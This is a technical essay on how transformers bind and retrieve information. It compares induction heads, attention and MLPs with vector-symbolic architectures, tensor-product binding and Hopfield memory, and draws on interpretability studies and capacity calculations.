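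In a normal transformer, M and Q₂ᵀK₂ must learn to match. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model to continue repeated sequences and saw a strong diagonal appear in Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁ at around step 2,000, just as the model began to copy unfamiliar sequences. In pretrained language models, they found that swapping query-key matrices among induction heads had only a mild effect on copying, while substituting matrices from random other heads did far more damage. The induction heads evidently read a common subspace, which Song and colleagues estimated from the weights. It had 50 of the stream's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's dimensions in the other models. The models copied nearly as well as before when a quarter of all heads were restricted to this subspace for computing attention, but copying largely failed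 when the subspace was removed from the same heads.

A shared subspace does not imply a single matrix M. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into rank-one pieces. Removing one piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so these heads share the mechanism that determines where they attend. But their output-value maps differed. The subspaces they read from overlapped no more than random ones, and the subspaces they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the heads carry different information. If so, the effective M is a weighted sum of several low-rank maps, which would be expected if a single head is too narrow to copy everything useful about the previous token.

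Induction heads can match tokens without unbinding. Masked diffusion language models fill in missing tokens in any order, and every gap starts with the same vector, so an induction head at a gap can't get the token it needs to match from the gap itself. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), first-layer heads write the neighbouring token's features at both the gap and the earlier occurrence, and the induction head matches the two. In the notation above, it compares Ma with Mu. If M is orthogonal, two bound vectors match if and only if their fillers do. The copying in these models is approximate. For one induction head, the copied token received the largest increase of any in the vocabulary for only about one in five source tokens.

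The single-token circuit accounts for under 2% of attention on prose, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026). If the last two tokens both match an earlier passage, the position after that passage gets over twice the weight it would get if only one matched, and a third matching token raises the weight further. A key that distinguishes these cases must depend on more than one earlier token. A simple way to do this would be b + M₁a + M₂z, with a separate matrix for each distance, though attention patterns alone cannot confirm that models use it. The filler can also be more than a single token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

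Further heads can bind vectors that already contain bound pairs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* works through a case with two heads in succession. If the first head gives one position a + M₁b and another a′ + M₁b′, and the second head then copies from the other position to the first, the result is

a + M₁b + M₂a′ + M₂M₁b′,

plus matching terms for positions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes each term as rotated into its own subspace, where a third head could use it in a query or key.

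### Slots for the current and previous entity

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for such subspaces in a large model, Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in turn. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. They recorded the stream in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character described so far.

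An ordinary linear probe has one direction for each trait. Theirs had four complete sets of directions, which they call slots, and a learned router that decides how much weight each slot gets. If Wₖ contains the directions of slot k, h is the stream vector and αₖ is the router's weight for a given character, the prediction is

softmax(Σₖ αₖWₖᵀh).

The probe learned to use one slot for the character being described and another for the previous character, although the slots' roles were not specified in advance. It identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy, but did much worse on earlier characters, except the first in the list. Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 30% with one slot, 47% with two and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. Adding a second slot brought a similar gain in Qwen3-0.6B and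 Llama-3.3-70B.

The weights of the current and previous slots correlated at only 0.11, so the vector for "this character is patient" has little in common with the one for "the previous character was patient", as expected under matrix binding with a random M. A rotation would also preserve the similarities among traits, so if patient and calm were similar in one slot, they would be equally similar in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey computed the similarity of every pair of traits within each slot and correlated the two lists. An exact rotation would give a correlation near one, but they found 0.34.

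This is evidence against pure matrix binding with an orthogonal matrix, such as a permutation or rotation. It does not rule out matrices in general, because some linear map can send any 15 linearly independent directions to any other 15. A low-rank head that keeps some features and drops others would also change the similarities. Probe weights only indirectly indicate the directions that a model writes, and errors in fitting them lower the correlation. The results are consistent with learned maps that copy information into separate subspaces and distort it in the process, without using a uniform operator.

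### Which slots the model uses

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Bogdan and Lindsey also intervened on the activations. In one test, the prompt listed six characters, including Alice, Bob, Carol and David in that order, and asked who came after Alice. They ran a second prompt with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David followed Alice, and transplanted the activations at Bob's and David's tokens into the first run. Bob's and David's own names and traits were the same in both prompts, so the transplant changed only what their tokens recorded about other characters. This shifted the answer from Bob towards David. The effect was stronger through keys than through values, as expected if the model finds Bob by matching Alice against the previous-entity slot, the way an induction circuit matches a token against the previous-token slot.

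MLP layers also read the previous-entity slot. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. When they changed the previous character's trait in the input to the MLPs at the current character's trait word, the model became more likely to report a conflict. The same change to keys and values did not have this effect. A sum of linear readouts from the two slots can't detect opposites in general, because whether "timid" conflicts depends on what the other trait is. The MLPs therefore probably do more here than pass the two slots on.

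For direct factual questions, the model did not use the previous-entity slot. Changing Alice's trait at her own tokens changed the model's answers about whether anyone was tall and who was tall. Changing the record of her trait at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although a probe could read it there. Normally the model's answers don't suffer, because it can attend to Alice's tokens instead.

Bogdan and Lindsey then used sentences that put two facts on one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A code with one matrix S for subjects and another T for verbs would store the following at "food":

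food + S(alice + bob) + T(prepares + consumes).

The sum for "drinks" would be the same apart from the word's own vector, so the model could not tell what Bob prepares. Separate slots for the current and previous subject would resolve the ambiguity only if the model could use both to answer. If it could use only one fact about each object, it could still score up to 75% by guessing the rest.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, often answered wrongly. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own fact. The newest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently. All the models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that reasons in writing first can split the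 sentence into separate statements.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways the newer models might succeed. The models might have a vector for each combination of subject and verb, which an additive code cannot provide. They might have slots that keep Alice with "prepares" and Bob with "consumes", and be able to search both. Or they might store one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop, so that no vector has to hold two bindings.

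## Is attention an unbinding step followed by cleanup?

An induction head retrieves a token by its predecessor, much as a VSA retrieves a filler by its role. More generally, an attention head compares its query with the key of every earlier token and returns a mixture of their values, so the keys could be roles, the values fillers, and the comparison an unbinding step. The softmax, which suppresses tokens that match poorly, would then be the cleanup. The unbinding description is exact for a head without softmax, but calling softmax a cleanup needs more qualification because it acts on the matching scores, not the retrieved values.

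### Attention without softmax

Let kⱼ and vⱼ be the key and value of token j, and let q be the query at the current position. A head that used its raw scores as weights would return

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q.

The two sides differ only in the order of multiplication. On the left, the head scores each token and then mixes the values. On the right, it builds a matrix from all the keys and values and then multiplies it by q. Each vⱼkⱼᵀ is the tensor product of a value and a key, so multiplying the matrix by q is tensor-product unbinding, which is exact if the keys are orthonormal.

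Linear attention models use the right-hand side. They keep a single matrix, add vkᵀ for each new token and then discard the key and value, so their memory does not grow with the text. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from normalisation, these models are equivalent to the "fast weight" networks Schmidhuber introduced in the early 1990s. In a fast-weight system, one network changes the weights of another while it processes its input. Schlag and colleagues identify keys with Smolensky's roles and values with his fillers. Smolensky assigned these vectors in advance, whereas a fast-weight network learns to produce them.

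At most d keys can be orthogonal in d dimensions. With more keys, every readout contains crosstalk. Suppose the keys are random unit vectors and the query equals k₁. The readout is then v₁ plus an unwanted term vⱼ(kⱼ·k₁) for each other pair, where the dot product has mean zero and variance 1/d. With 1,000 pairs, 128 dimensions and random values, the 999 unwanted terms sum to a vector about √(999/128) ≈ 2.8 times as long as v₁.

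Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, give the general rule that squared noise divided by squared signal is about N/d for N stored pairs. Spreading the keys as evenly as possible helps a little. According to *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), noise then overtakes signal when the number of stored pairs reaches twice the number of key features. Trained keys are neither random nor evenly spread, so *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) relates crosstalk to the measured geometry of the keys.

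A noisy readout can still be useful if a cleanup memory follows. In the example with 1,000 pairs, if the values also have 128 random entries, comparing the output with all 1,000 values would identify the right one about two times in three. But a linear attention head can't make this comparison, because it has discarded the individual values.

A purely additive memory also cannot replace what it has stored. Suppose a text places a ring in a box and later replaces it with a coin, and both statements produce the same key k. Reading with k returns ring + coin. Schlag and colleagues therefore use the delta rule, which first reads the current value Wk from the memory matrix W and writes only the difference:

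W ← W + b(v − Wk)kᵀ,

where b is a learned writing strength between zero and one. If b is one and k has length one, reading with k now returns v, the coin, and nothing of the ring. A softmax head keeps both pairs. If their keys are identical, it gives them equal weight and returns the average of ring and coin, so it needs some further cue in the key, such as position, to prefer the later statement.

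### What softmax cleans up

A standard head multiplies each score by β, usually 1/√d, and replaces it with its exponential, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose that after scaling, the right key's score leads those of 999 others by 10. Its weight is

e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999) = 22,026/23,025 ≈ 0.96.

Each of the others gets a weight of about 0.00004. If their values are random vectors of equal length, together they add noise about 0.0014 times as large as the signal.

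A lead of 10 is plausible. If a key has 128 random entries of variance one, its scaled score with itself is about √128 ≈ 11.3, while its scores with other keys are typically between −1 and 1. For such keys and 1,000 pairs, Zhong and colleagues' formula gives noise of about 0.001 times the signal, compared with 2.8 times without the exponential. To keep the noise constant as N grows, linear attention needs the number of entries in each key to grow in proportion to N, while growth in proportion to (log N)² is enough with softmax.

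Softmax performs this cleanup earlier than a VSA would. A VSA cleans up the noisy filler after unbinding. An attention head compares the query with the stored keys, sharpens the result, and only then reads the values. This cleans up the role, but the head never compares a value with anything, so a value that was already noisy when the head computed it from its token comes out just as noisy.

Several memory models fit the same formula and differ only in how they sharpen the scores, a step that *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) calls the separation function. Leaving the scores unchanged gives linear attention, and applying a threshold gives sparse distributed memory, an older design described below. Without noise, keeping only the largest score works best.

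Zhong and colleagues also apply the formula to plain MLPs. In Bσ(Ax), the rows of A act as keys and the columns of B as values, although training fixes both. With random keys, a ReLU removes the negative matches but leaves the positive ones unchanged. This halves the squared noise, which is a far weaker cleanup than the exponential provides.

### The Hopfield update

John Hopfield's 1982 network is an associative memory for patterns of ±1 entries. It starts from a damaged pattern and updates one entry at a time until nothing changes. Its weight matrix is a sum of terms xxᵀ, one for each stored pattern x, so it is an outer-product memory that binds every pattern to itself. Taking the sign of each result serves as cleanup. Each change lowers a quantity called the energy, and the stored patterns lie at its low points if there are few enough of them. Dehghani (2026) explains in *Memory as an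 Energy Landscape* that the limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit came from later work and applies to random patterns in very large networks.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for vectors with continuous entries. Let the columns of X be the stored patterns x₁, …, x_N, and let ξ be the current state. Up to a constant, the energy is

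E(ξ) = ½ξ·ξ − (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ·ξ).

The first term keeps ξ from growing without limit, and the second lowers the energy when ξ matches a stored pattern. The gradient of the first term is ξ. The gradient of the logarithm, divided by β, is the average of the patterns with softmax weights. Together they give

∇E(ξ) = ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ).

A gradient step of size one replaces ξ with ξ − ∇E(ξ), so the ξ terms cancel and the new state is

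X softmax(βXᵀξ).

This is the output of an attention head whose query is ξ and whose keys and values are both the stored patterns. It is also a soft version of VSA cleanup, since it takes a noisy vector and returns something close to the nearest stored vector. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the step makes the energy converge to that of a stationary point. To get attention with separate values, they multiply the result by one more matrix.

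Their best-known result is that such a network can store exponentially many patterns. They count a pattern as stored if it has a surrounding sphere, separate from those of the other patterns, from which every starting point converges to the same final state. For patterns drawn at random from a sphere of radius K√(d − 1), the number the network can store is, with probability 1 − p, at least

√p · c^((d−1)/4),

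where c depends on β, K, d and p. Ramsauer and colleagues give c for two settings, both with β = 1 and p = 0.001. In 20 dimensions with K = 3, c is 3.15 and the formula guarantees 7 patterns. In 75 dimensions with K = 1, c is 1.37 and it guarantees about 11. The exponential growth appears only later. With K = 1, the guarantee is about 490 patterns in 129 dimensions and about 5 million in 257.

These figures depend on the scaling. With β = 1 and 129 dimensions, a pattern's score with itself is 128. The usual β of 1/√d reduces this score to about 11, and the guaranteed capacity then falls below one pattern. The formula is only a lower bound, and the earlier calculation shows that a head can read from 1,000 random keys at this scale. Still, exponential capacity requires long keys or a large β as well as a softmax.

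A similar condition applies to retrieval in one step. Let Δ be the separation of a pattern xᵢ, meaning its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern, and let M be the length of the longest pattern. If the starting point and the final state both lie within 1/(2βM) of xᵢ, one update lands within

2e(N − 1)M · exp(−βΔ)

of xᵢ. For 1,000 patterns and βΔ = 10, this allows an error of up to a quarter of M. For βΔ = 20, it allows about 0.00001 of M. One step is therefore enough when patterns are well separated and the query is already close to one of them.

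### Searching for two properties at once

The exponential has another effect that matters for binding. Suppose that every token describes one object and that its key is an additive code c + s for the object's colour and shape. The query is c′ + s′, and colour vectors are orthogonal to shape vectors. The score is then c·c′ + s·s′, and because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), the unnormalised attention weight is

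exp(βc·c′) · exp(βs·s′).

Softmax turns the sum of two matches into a product, so a head can attend to a conjunction of colour and shape even though the key does not contain their product.

Take a text with 100 objects, one for each combination of ten colours and ten shapes, and a query for the red square. Let each matching property add 5 to the scaled score. The red square scores 10, the 18 objects that share only its colour or only its shape score 5, and the other 81 score 0. The red square's weight is

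e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 18e⁵ + 81) ≈ 0.89.

If a head used the scores themselves as weights, the red square would get 10 out of a total of 100, and the half-matching objects would get the other 90.

The missing product appears in the series expansion of exp(q·k), which is the sum of (q·k)ᵐ/m! over all m ≥ 0. Each power (q·k)ᵐ is the dot product of two tensors, the m-fold tensor products of q and k with themselves. For k = c + s, the key tensor with m = 2 contains the tensor product of c and s, which binds colour to shape. Zhong and colleagues use this expansion to describe softmax attention as linear attention with infinitely long keys, although they found that limited numerical precision cuts the series off at around the seventh or eighth power. The head never forms the bound pair explicitly, because the exponential computes the dot product of the long vectors from the single number q·k.

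Linear attention has to store the product explicitly to get the same effect. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, give every token a second key k′ and add the three-way tensor product of k, k′ and v to the memory. Reading with two queries returns

Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)(q′·k′ⱼ)vⱼ,

which weights each value by the product of two matches. If both keys have length d, the memory needs d³ numbers instead of d² and can hold d² associations exactly instead of d. In a test that asked small models to recall the value for each of many keys, a second key of length 16 let a model store about 16 times as many pairs with only 8% more parameters. In language models of about 400 million parameters, a second key of length four raised average accuracy on six recall tasks from 26.2% to 31.1%. A standard transformer of the same size reached 41.6%.

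Searching for a conjunction works only if each position holds one object. If a single key contains red + square + blue + circle, queries for a red circle and a red square get the same score, and the binding problem returns. Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences that put two facts on the word "food" create this situation. The search also produces only a weight, so later layers receive the value of the object that matched but no vector for the conjunction itself.

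### Sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, from 1988, produces similar weights without computing an exponential. Its addresses are long binary vectors, and it has many storage locations at fixed random addresses. To write an item, the memory adds the item's content to every location whose address differs from the item's in at most a set number of bits. To read, it averages the content of all locations within the same distance of the query. An item therefore counts once for every location within that distance of both its address and the query.

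The number of these shared locations falls roughly exponentially as the query moves away from the item's address. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) derives softmax attention from this fact, as an approximation that requires unit-length keys and queries and a suitable β. The approximation breaks down for distant items, whose regions share no locations with the query's, but softmax gives these items almost no weight. In one respect, Kanerva's memory is closer to a VSA than attention is, because each location holds the sum of everything written to it.

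Bricken and Pehlevan also looked at translation models that normalise their queries and keys and learn β, and found that the heads had learned values between 10 and 25. These lie between the β that suits a sparse distributed memory with noisy queries and the β that suits one with clean queries, although both of those values assume random patterns. With β = 10, an exact match scores 10 higher than an orthogonal key, as in the earlier example.

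### Where trained heads differ from the model

Dehghani points out that attention corresponds exactly to a Hopfield network only if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. In the extended version by Ramsauer and colleagues, values are a linear function of keys. An ordinary head computes its values directly from the token vectors with a separate matrix, so they need not be a linear function of the keys. Induction heads depend on this. In "Ann Lee", the useful part of the key at "Lee" is ann and the value is lee, and no fixed linear function of ann could give lee in one text and a different surname in another. The Hopfield energy still describes how such a head matches queries to keys, but the head's output is not a cleaned-up version of the query.

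Bricken and Pehlevan also found that many tokens with very small attention weights have value vectors so long that they dominate the weighted sum. A weight of 0.96 on the right token therefore gives a clean readout only if the other value vectors are not much longer than that token's.

A Hopfield network also repeats its update, while a transformer applies each layer once, and the next layer has different weights. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found tasks for which a single step is best. They gave a one-layer attention model 500 example vectors from an unknown distribution, such as points on a sphere, followed by a noisy vector from the same distribution, and trained it to remove the noise. Starting from random weights, the model learned query-key and output-value matrices close to multiples of the identity. The keys and values were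 therefore essentially the examples, and the layer performed one gradient step on a Hopfield energy.

One step is best here because the softmax weights can act as probabilities that each example was the original. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the probability density of observing z when the original was example x is proportional to exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²). For examples of equal length, this is proportional to exp(x·z/σ²), which is the softmax numerator with β = 1/σ². As the number of examples grows, their weighted average approaches the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Returning the nearest example would be less accurate. Repeating the step can also make the result worse, because the state may move to a low point of the energy that is only weakly related to the noisy vector.

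Here attention behaved as an associative memory in the strict sense, yet it did not return a stored item. Many heads in language models don't return one either. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens a head in BERT-family models needs to reach 90% of its total attention. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of all tokens. In the last layers, heads most often needed between 1/32 and 1/8 of them, or 16 to 64 tokens in a text of 512. In Hopfield terms, these heads are in metastable states, which are averages over groups of similar patterns. Such averages can be useful, as the denoising experiment shows, but computing them is not cleanup in the VSA sense.

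According to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025), standard attention is a limiting case of a more general family of Hopfield networks, which have a hidden state in addition to the visible one. Restoring the hidden state lets layers share attention scores, and this reduced the tendency of token vectors to become alike in deeper layers.

### When cleanup fails in long texts

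Cleanup by softmax gets weaker as the number of tokens grows. A score that leads 999 others by 10 gets a weight of 0.96, but the same lead over 100,000 others gives 0.18, and over a million it gives 0.02. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the general result that no fixed lead is enough as the context keeps growing. To keep the weight at 0.96, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, reaching about 17 for a million. Heads with normalised queries and keys cannot keep increasing their lead, because their scores are bounded. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that with bounded scores, every softmax weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n tokens. It proposes an alternative to softmax that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens far enough below the best match, so adding more of them does not change the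 result.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. The model was trained on 256 documents at a time and tested on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the overall size of the output barely changed. Yet at every collection size, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. Matching also got worse as the collection grew, but it declined less than the readout.

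One remedy multiplied the scores by a factor proportional to log N, where N is the number of documents. If the factor is log N itself, a score lead of Δ contributes exp(Δ log N) = N^Δ, which grows faster than the number of competitors when Δ exceeds one. Adding a dummy entry to absorb spare attention barely helped, as expected, because it does not change the ratio of attention between right and wrong documents. Combined with a method that limits how many documents some layers attend to, the scaling raised accuracy on the largest collection of web search queries from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional retrieval system built from the same base model reached 20.2%.

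### Does a head bind anything?

Dhayalkar combines these ideas by arguing that queries and keys define roles, values are fillers, and attention weights perform soft unbinding. He expects the comparison with a VSA to hold best when keys are nearly orthogonal, when a head attends to only a few tokens, and when normalisation keeps vectors at a consistent scale. The calculations above support all three conditions. He accepts that real heads often don't meet these conditions, because their keys overlap, they serve several purposes at once, and their attention may be diffuse. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but he proposes measures of how "VSA-like" a head is.

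The thesis is convincing about unbinding but less so about binding. Linear attention does exactly what unbinding requires, retrieval by role, and a softmax head does it with much less noise. For binding, Dhayalkar contrasts the "hard" operation of VSAs, which computes a new vector from role and filler, with a soft version in which the attention weight measures the strength of the binding. But this weight depends on the query and the keys, so it compares one role with other roles. Changing a token's value would leave its weight unchanged, and nothing in the head multiplies a key by its value.

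Schlag and colleagues describe the standard transformer as storing pairs of key and value vectors by concatenation, as a lookup table does. The table keeps each key in the same row as its value, so it doesn't need a vector that represents the pair.

One argument for treating attention as unbinding is that a softmax head's output is identical, up to normalisation, to that of an outer-product memory with infinitely long keys. Someone who saw only the queries and outputs could not tell whether the head looked values up or unbound them. The distinction therefore does not affect what a head can retrieve.

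Storing a pair as a row in a lookup table instead of a bound vector affects the rest of the network. A bound pair in a VSA is itself a vector, so a system can add it to other pairs, send it elsewhere or bind it to a further role to build a nested structure. A row in a lookup table stays where it is, and only heads in the same layer can use it. When a head reads the row, it passes on the value without the key. After the induction head has retrieved lee, the stream at the second "Ann" contains ann plus a transformed copy of lee. The transformation is again matrix binding with a role fixed in the weights. An MLP in the next layer can use that sum, but it never receives a product of the matched key and its value. A researcher looking for bound vectors in the residual stream could therefore find none, even in a model that always retrieves the right value.

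The lookup also requires the role and the filler to be at the same position already, because a head computes a token's key and value from the same stream vector. Sometimes a single word supplies both, as when it names an object and its type. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head puts them at the same position. Whether language models use this arrangement to store the attributes of people and things described in a text is an empirical question.

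Dhayalkar's proposed architectures reflect the difference. He suggests binding heads that replace the usual linear value projection with an elementwise product of learned role vectors and filler vectors from the residual stream. If the role vectors are fixed after training, such a head still cannot bind a filler to a role that comes from the text. Binding to such a role requires an elementwise product of two activations, which gated MLP layers compute but ordinary attention heads do not.

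## Why is full tensor-product binding costly, and what do low-rank versions keep?

The tensor product contains every product of a role entry and a filler entry, so two vectors of length 1,000 give a million products. The tensor product of two vectors of length 64 fills an entire residual stream of width 4,096.

Nesting multiplies the size again. Binding that 4,096-entry pair to a further role of length 64 takes 262,144 numbers, and one more level takes 16.8 million. If a filler and the c roles attached to it (its "context" in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, 2026) all have length d, the bound result has dᶜ⁺¹ entries. Tensors with different numbers of roles also have different shapes, so a network can't add them directly. Dhayalkar prefers VSAs to tensor products as a model of transformers partly because VSA vectors keep a fixed length, as the residual stream does.

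A full tensor product can be as compact as any linear code. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) encodes the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the pairs (2, first), (1, second) and (7, third). If the roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum of the tensor products is the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 placed side by side. With digit vectors of length 64, this takes 192 numbers, and no linear code could store three arbitrary vectors of that length in fewer. A stream of width 4,096 could hold eight roles with fillers of length 512. Tensor products become large when the role vectors are long, as they are if any word in the text can serve as a role.

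For random vectors, the tensor product has no advantage over the elementwise product at equal storage. Suppose a memory of 4,096 numbers stores either tensor products of unit vectors of length 64 or elementwise products of ±1 vectors of length 4,096. We can test whether it contains the pair (r, f) by taking its dot product with the code for (r, f), scaled so that a stored pair gives 1. An unrelated pair adds noise of typical size 1/64 in both codes. In the tensor code this is 1/8 for the roles times 1/8 for the fillers, and in the elementwise code it is 1/√4,096. If f also fills another role, that pair adds noise of about 1/8 in the tensor code but 1/64 in the elementwise code. The tensor code is better when the roles are exactly orthogonal, because pairs with other roles then add no noise, but at length 64 there can be only 64 such roles.

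A network can also use a linear compression of the tensor product, as every bilinear operator does. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes such codes as linearly transformed tensor product representations. A network's vectors can fit such a representation even if the network never computes d² products.

### Heads and bilinear layers as factorisations

An attention head with an unrestricted score matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 would have 16.8 million weights, one for each product xᵢyⱼ of the receiver's and sender's entries. A head of dimension 128 factors this matrix as QᵀK, with about 1 million weights. If qₙ and kₙ are the rows of Q and K, its score is

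Σₙ (qₙ·x)(kₙ·y),

a sum of 128 products instead of 16.8 million.

The same factorisation works for an operator with a vector output. The table Pᵢⱼₖ that defines a general bilinear operator has d³ entries, or 68.7 billion at width 4,096. A bilinear layer with h neurons, given a role r and a filler f, computes

output k = Σₙ Cₖₙ(aₙ·r)(bₙ·f),

where aₙ and bₙ are rows of A and B. This amounts to setting Pᵢⱼₖ = Σₙ aₙᵢbₙⱼCₖₙ, a factorisation of rank h with 3dh weights. With 16,384 neurons that is 201 million, about 340 times fewer than the full table. An arbitrary table has d³ independent entries, so a layer would need at least d²/3 neurons, or 5.6 million, to reproduce it.

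*Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) reaches the same form by starting with a plain MLP and giving every neuron its own query and key matrices, both applied to the current token. A layer with 16,384 neurons and width 4,096 would then need 275 billion query weights and as many key weights. If each neuron's combined query-key matrix has rank one, its score reduces to (aₙ·x)(bₙ·x), which is a neuron of a bilinear layer or, with an activation function on one factor, of a gated layer.

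### What the factors confuse

A small example shows what a factorisation can lose. Suppose that a code must distinguish the fraction a/b from b/a, with roles for the numerator and denominator:

num = (1, 1, 1, −1)
den = (1, 1, −1, −1)
a = (1, −1, 1, 1)
b = (−1, −1, 1, −1)

With the elementwise product, a/b becomes a ⊙ num + b ⊙ den = (0, −2, 0, 0), and b/a becomes exactly the same vector. In general, the two codes differ by

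(a − b) ⊙ (num − den).

Here the roles differ only in their third entry and the fillers only in their first and fourth, so every product is zero. The full tensor product also multiplies the third role entry by the first and fourth filler entries, so it gives the fractions different representations. This works for any two different fillers and any two different roles.

Swapping the fillers of two roles changes a bilinear neuron's output only if the neuron reads different values from the two roles and different values from the two fillers. For random ±1 vectors, each entry of the elementwise product has a one in four chance of changing, so the chance that none of 64 entries changes is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million. Low-rank factors therefore keep nearly all distinctions between random pairs, but they lose distinctions that lie entirely in directions no neuron reads.

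Attention scores have the same blind spots: if Qz = 0, a head gives x and x + z identical scores.

### How much rank do heads need?

Trained heads use much of their available rank. In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined the score matrices of 9,512 heads in 14 models, from GPT-2 to Mistral Small 24B, with head dimensions between 64 and 128. He measured effective rank by the participation ratio (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and n for a matrix with n equal nonzero singular values. The median was 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads fell below 2, so a typical head sums dozens of products.

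O'Desky also found that between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model were more symmetric than random matrices. A symmetric matrix gives two tokens the same score whichever one is the query, as a head that matches similar tokens would.

These figures describe the weights, and ordinary text may not use every direction in them. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) computed the queries and keys of Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text. The singular values of these queries and keys fell off quickly, so a low-rank approximation loses little.

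More dimensions cannot always replace more heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that k heads in a single attention layer without an MLP can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, however wide the vectors and however precise the arithmetic. When bits are written as ±1, their parity is their product, which is what each entry of an elementwise binding computes. One entry of a role–filler product therefore takes two heads in such a layer, and an entry that multiplies two roles and a filler takes three. With one head for each possible product of the bits, 2ⁿ heads are enough to compute any function of n bits, and almost all functions need nearly that many. A multiplicative MLP doesn't need these extra heads because it multiplies directly.

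Low rank works well when the task is only to match tokens from a fixed list. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyzes how many "this token attends to that one" relations a layer can store. In the simplest construction, each token's key is a random signature of ±1 entries, and a token that should attend to it gets the same signature as its query. Because random signatures are nearly orthogonal, their length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

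That construction assumes one residual-stream dimension per token. When tokens outnumber dimensions, the total key dimension, summed over heads, must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relations divided by the stream's width, times a logarithmic factor. For a million relations at width 4,096, this formula gives a few thousand dimensions if the constant factor is near one. For comparison, 32 heads of 128 dimensions each have a total of 4,096. Adler also found that many small heads store more relations than a few large ones with the same total dimension, even if each token has only one target, because each small head handles fewer relations and so has less interference between them. The advantage persisted in a one-layer transformer trained on frozen GPT-2 embeddings.

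Low rank hurts performance when the inputs have no small set of important directions. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) gave transformers a list of random vectors x, each followed by its dot product with a hidden vector w, and asked for the dot product of w with a new x. Models with eight heads failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. At width 512, a model with one 512-dimensional head per layer learned the task, while a model with eight 64-dimensional heads per layer did not.

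Kuang and colleagues then replaced the product QᵀK with structured matrices that have full rank but few weights. One of these, the block tensor train, alternates block-diagonal matrices with fixed permutations. At width 4,096, its smallest version has about 524,000 weights, half as many as a rank-128 factorisation, yet it can have rank 4,096. With eight such heads, a model of width 256 learned the regression task. A high-rank matrix can therefore have few weights, unless it must be free to weight every product separately. Kuang and colleagues add that the low-rank bottleneck does not seem to hurt language modelling.

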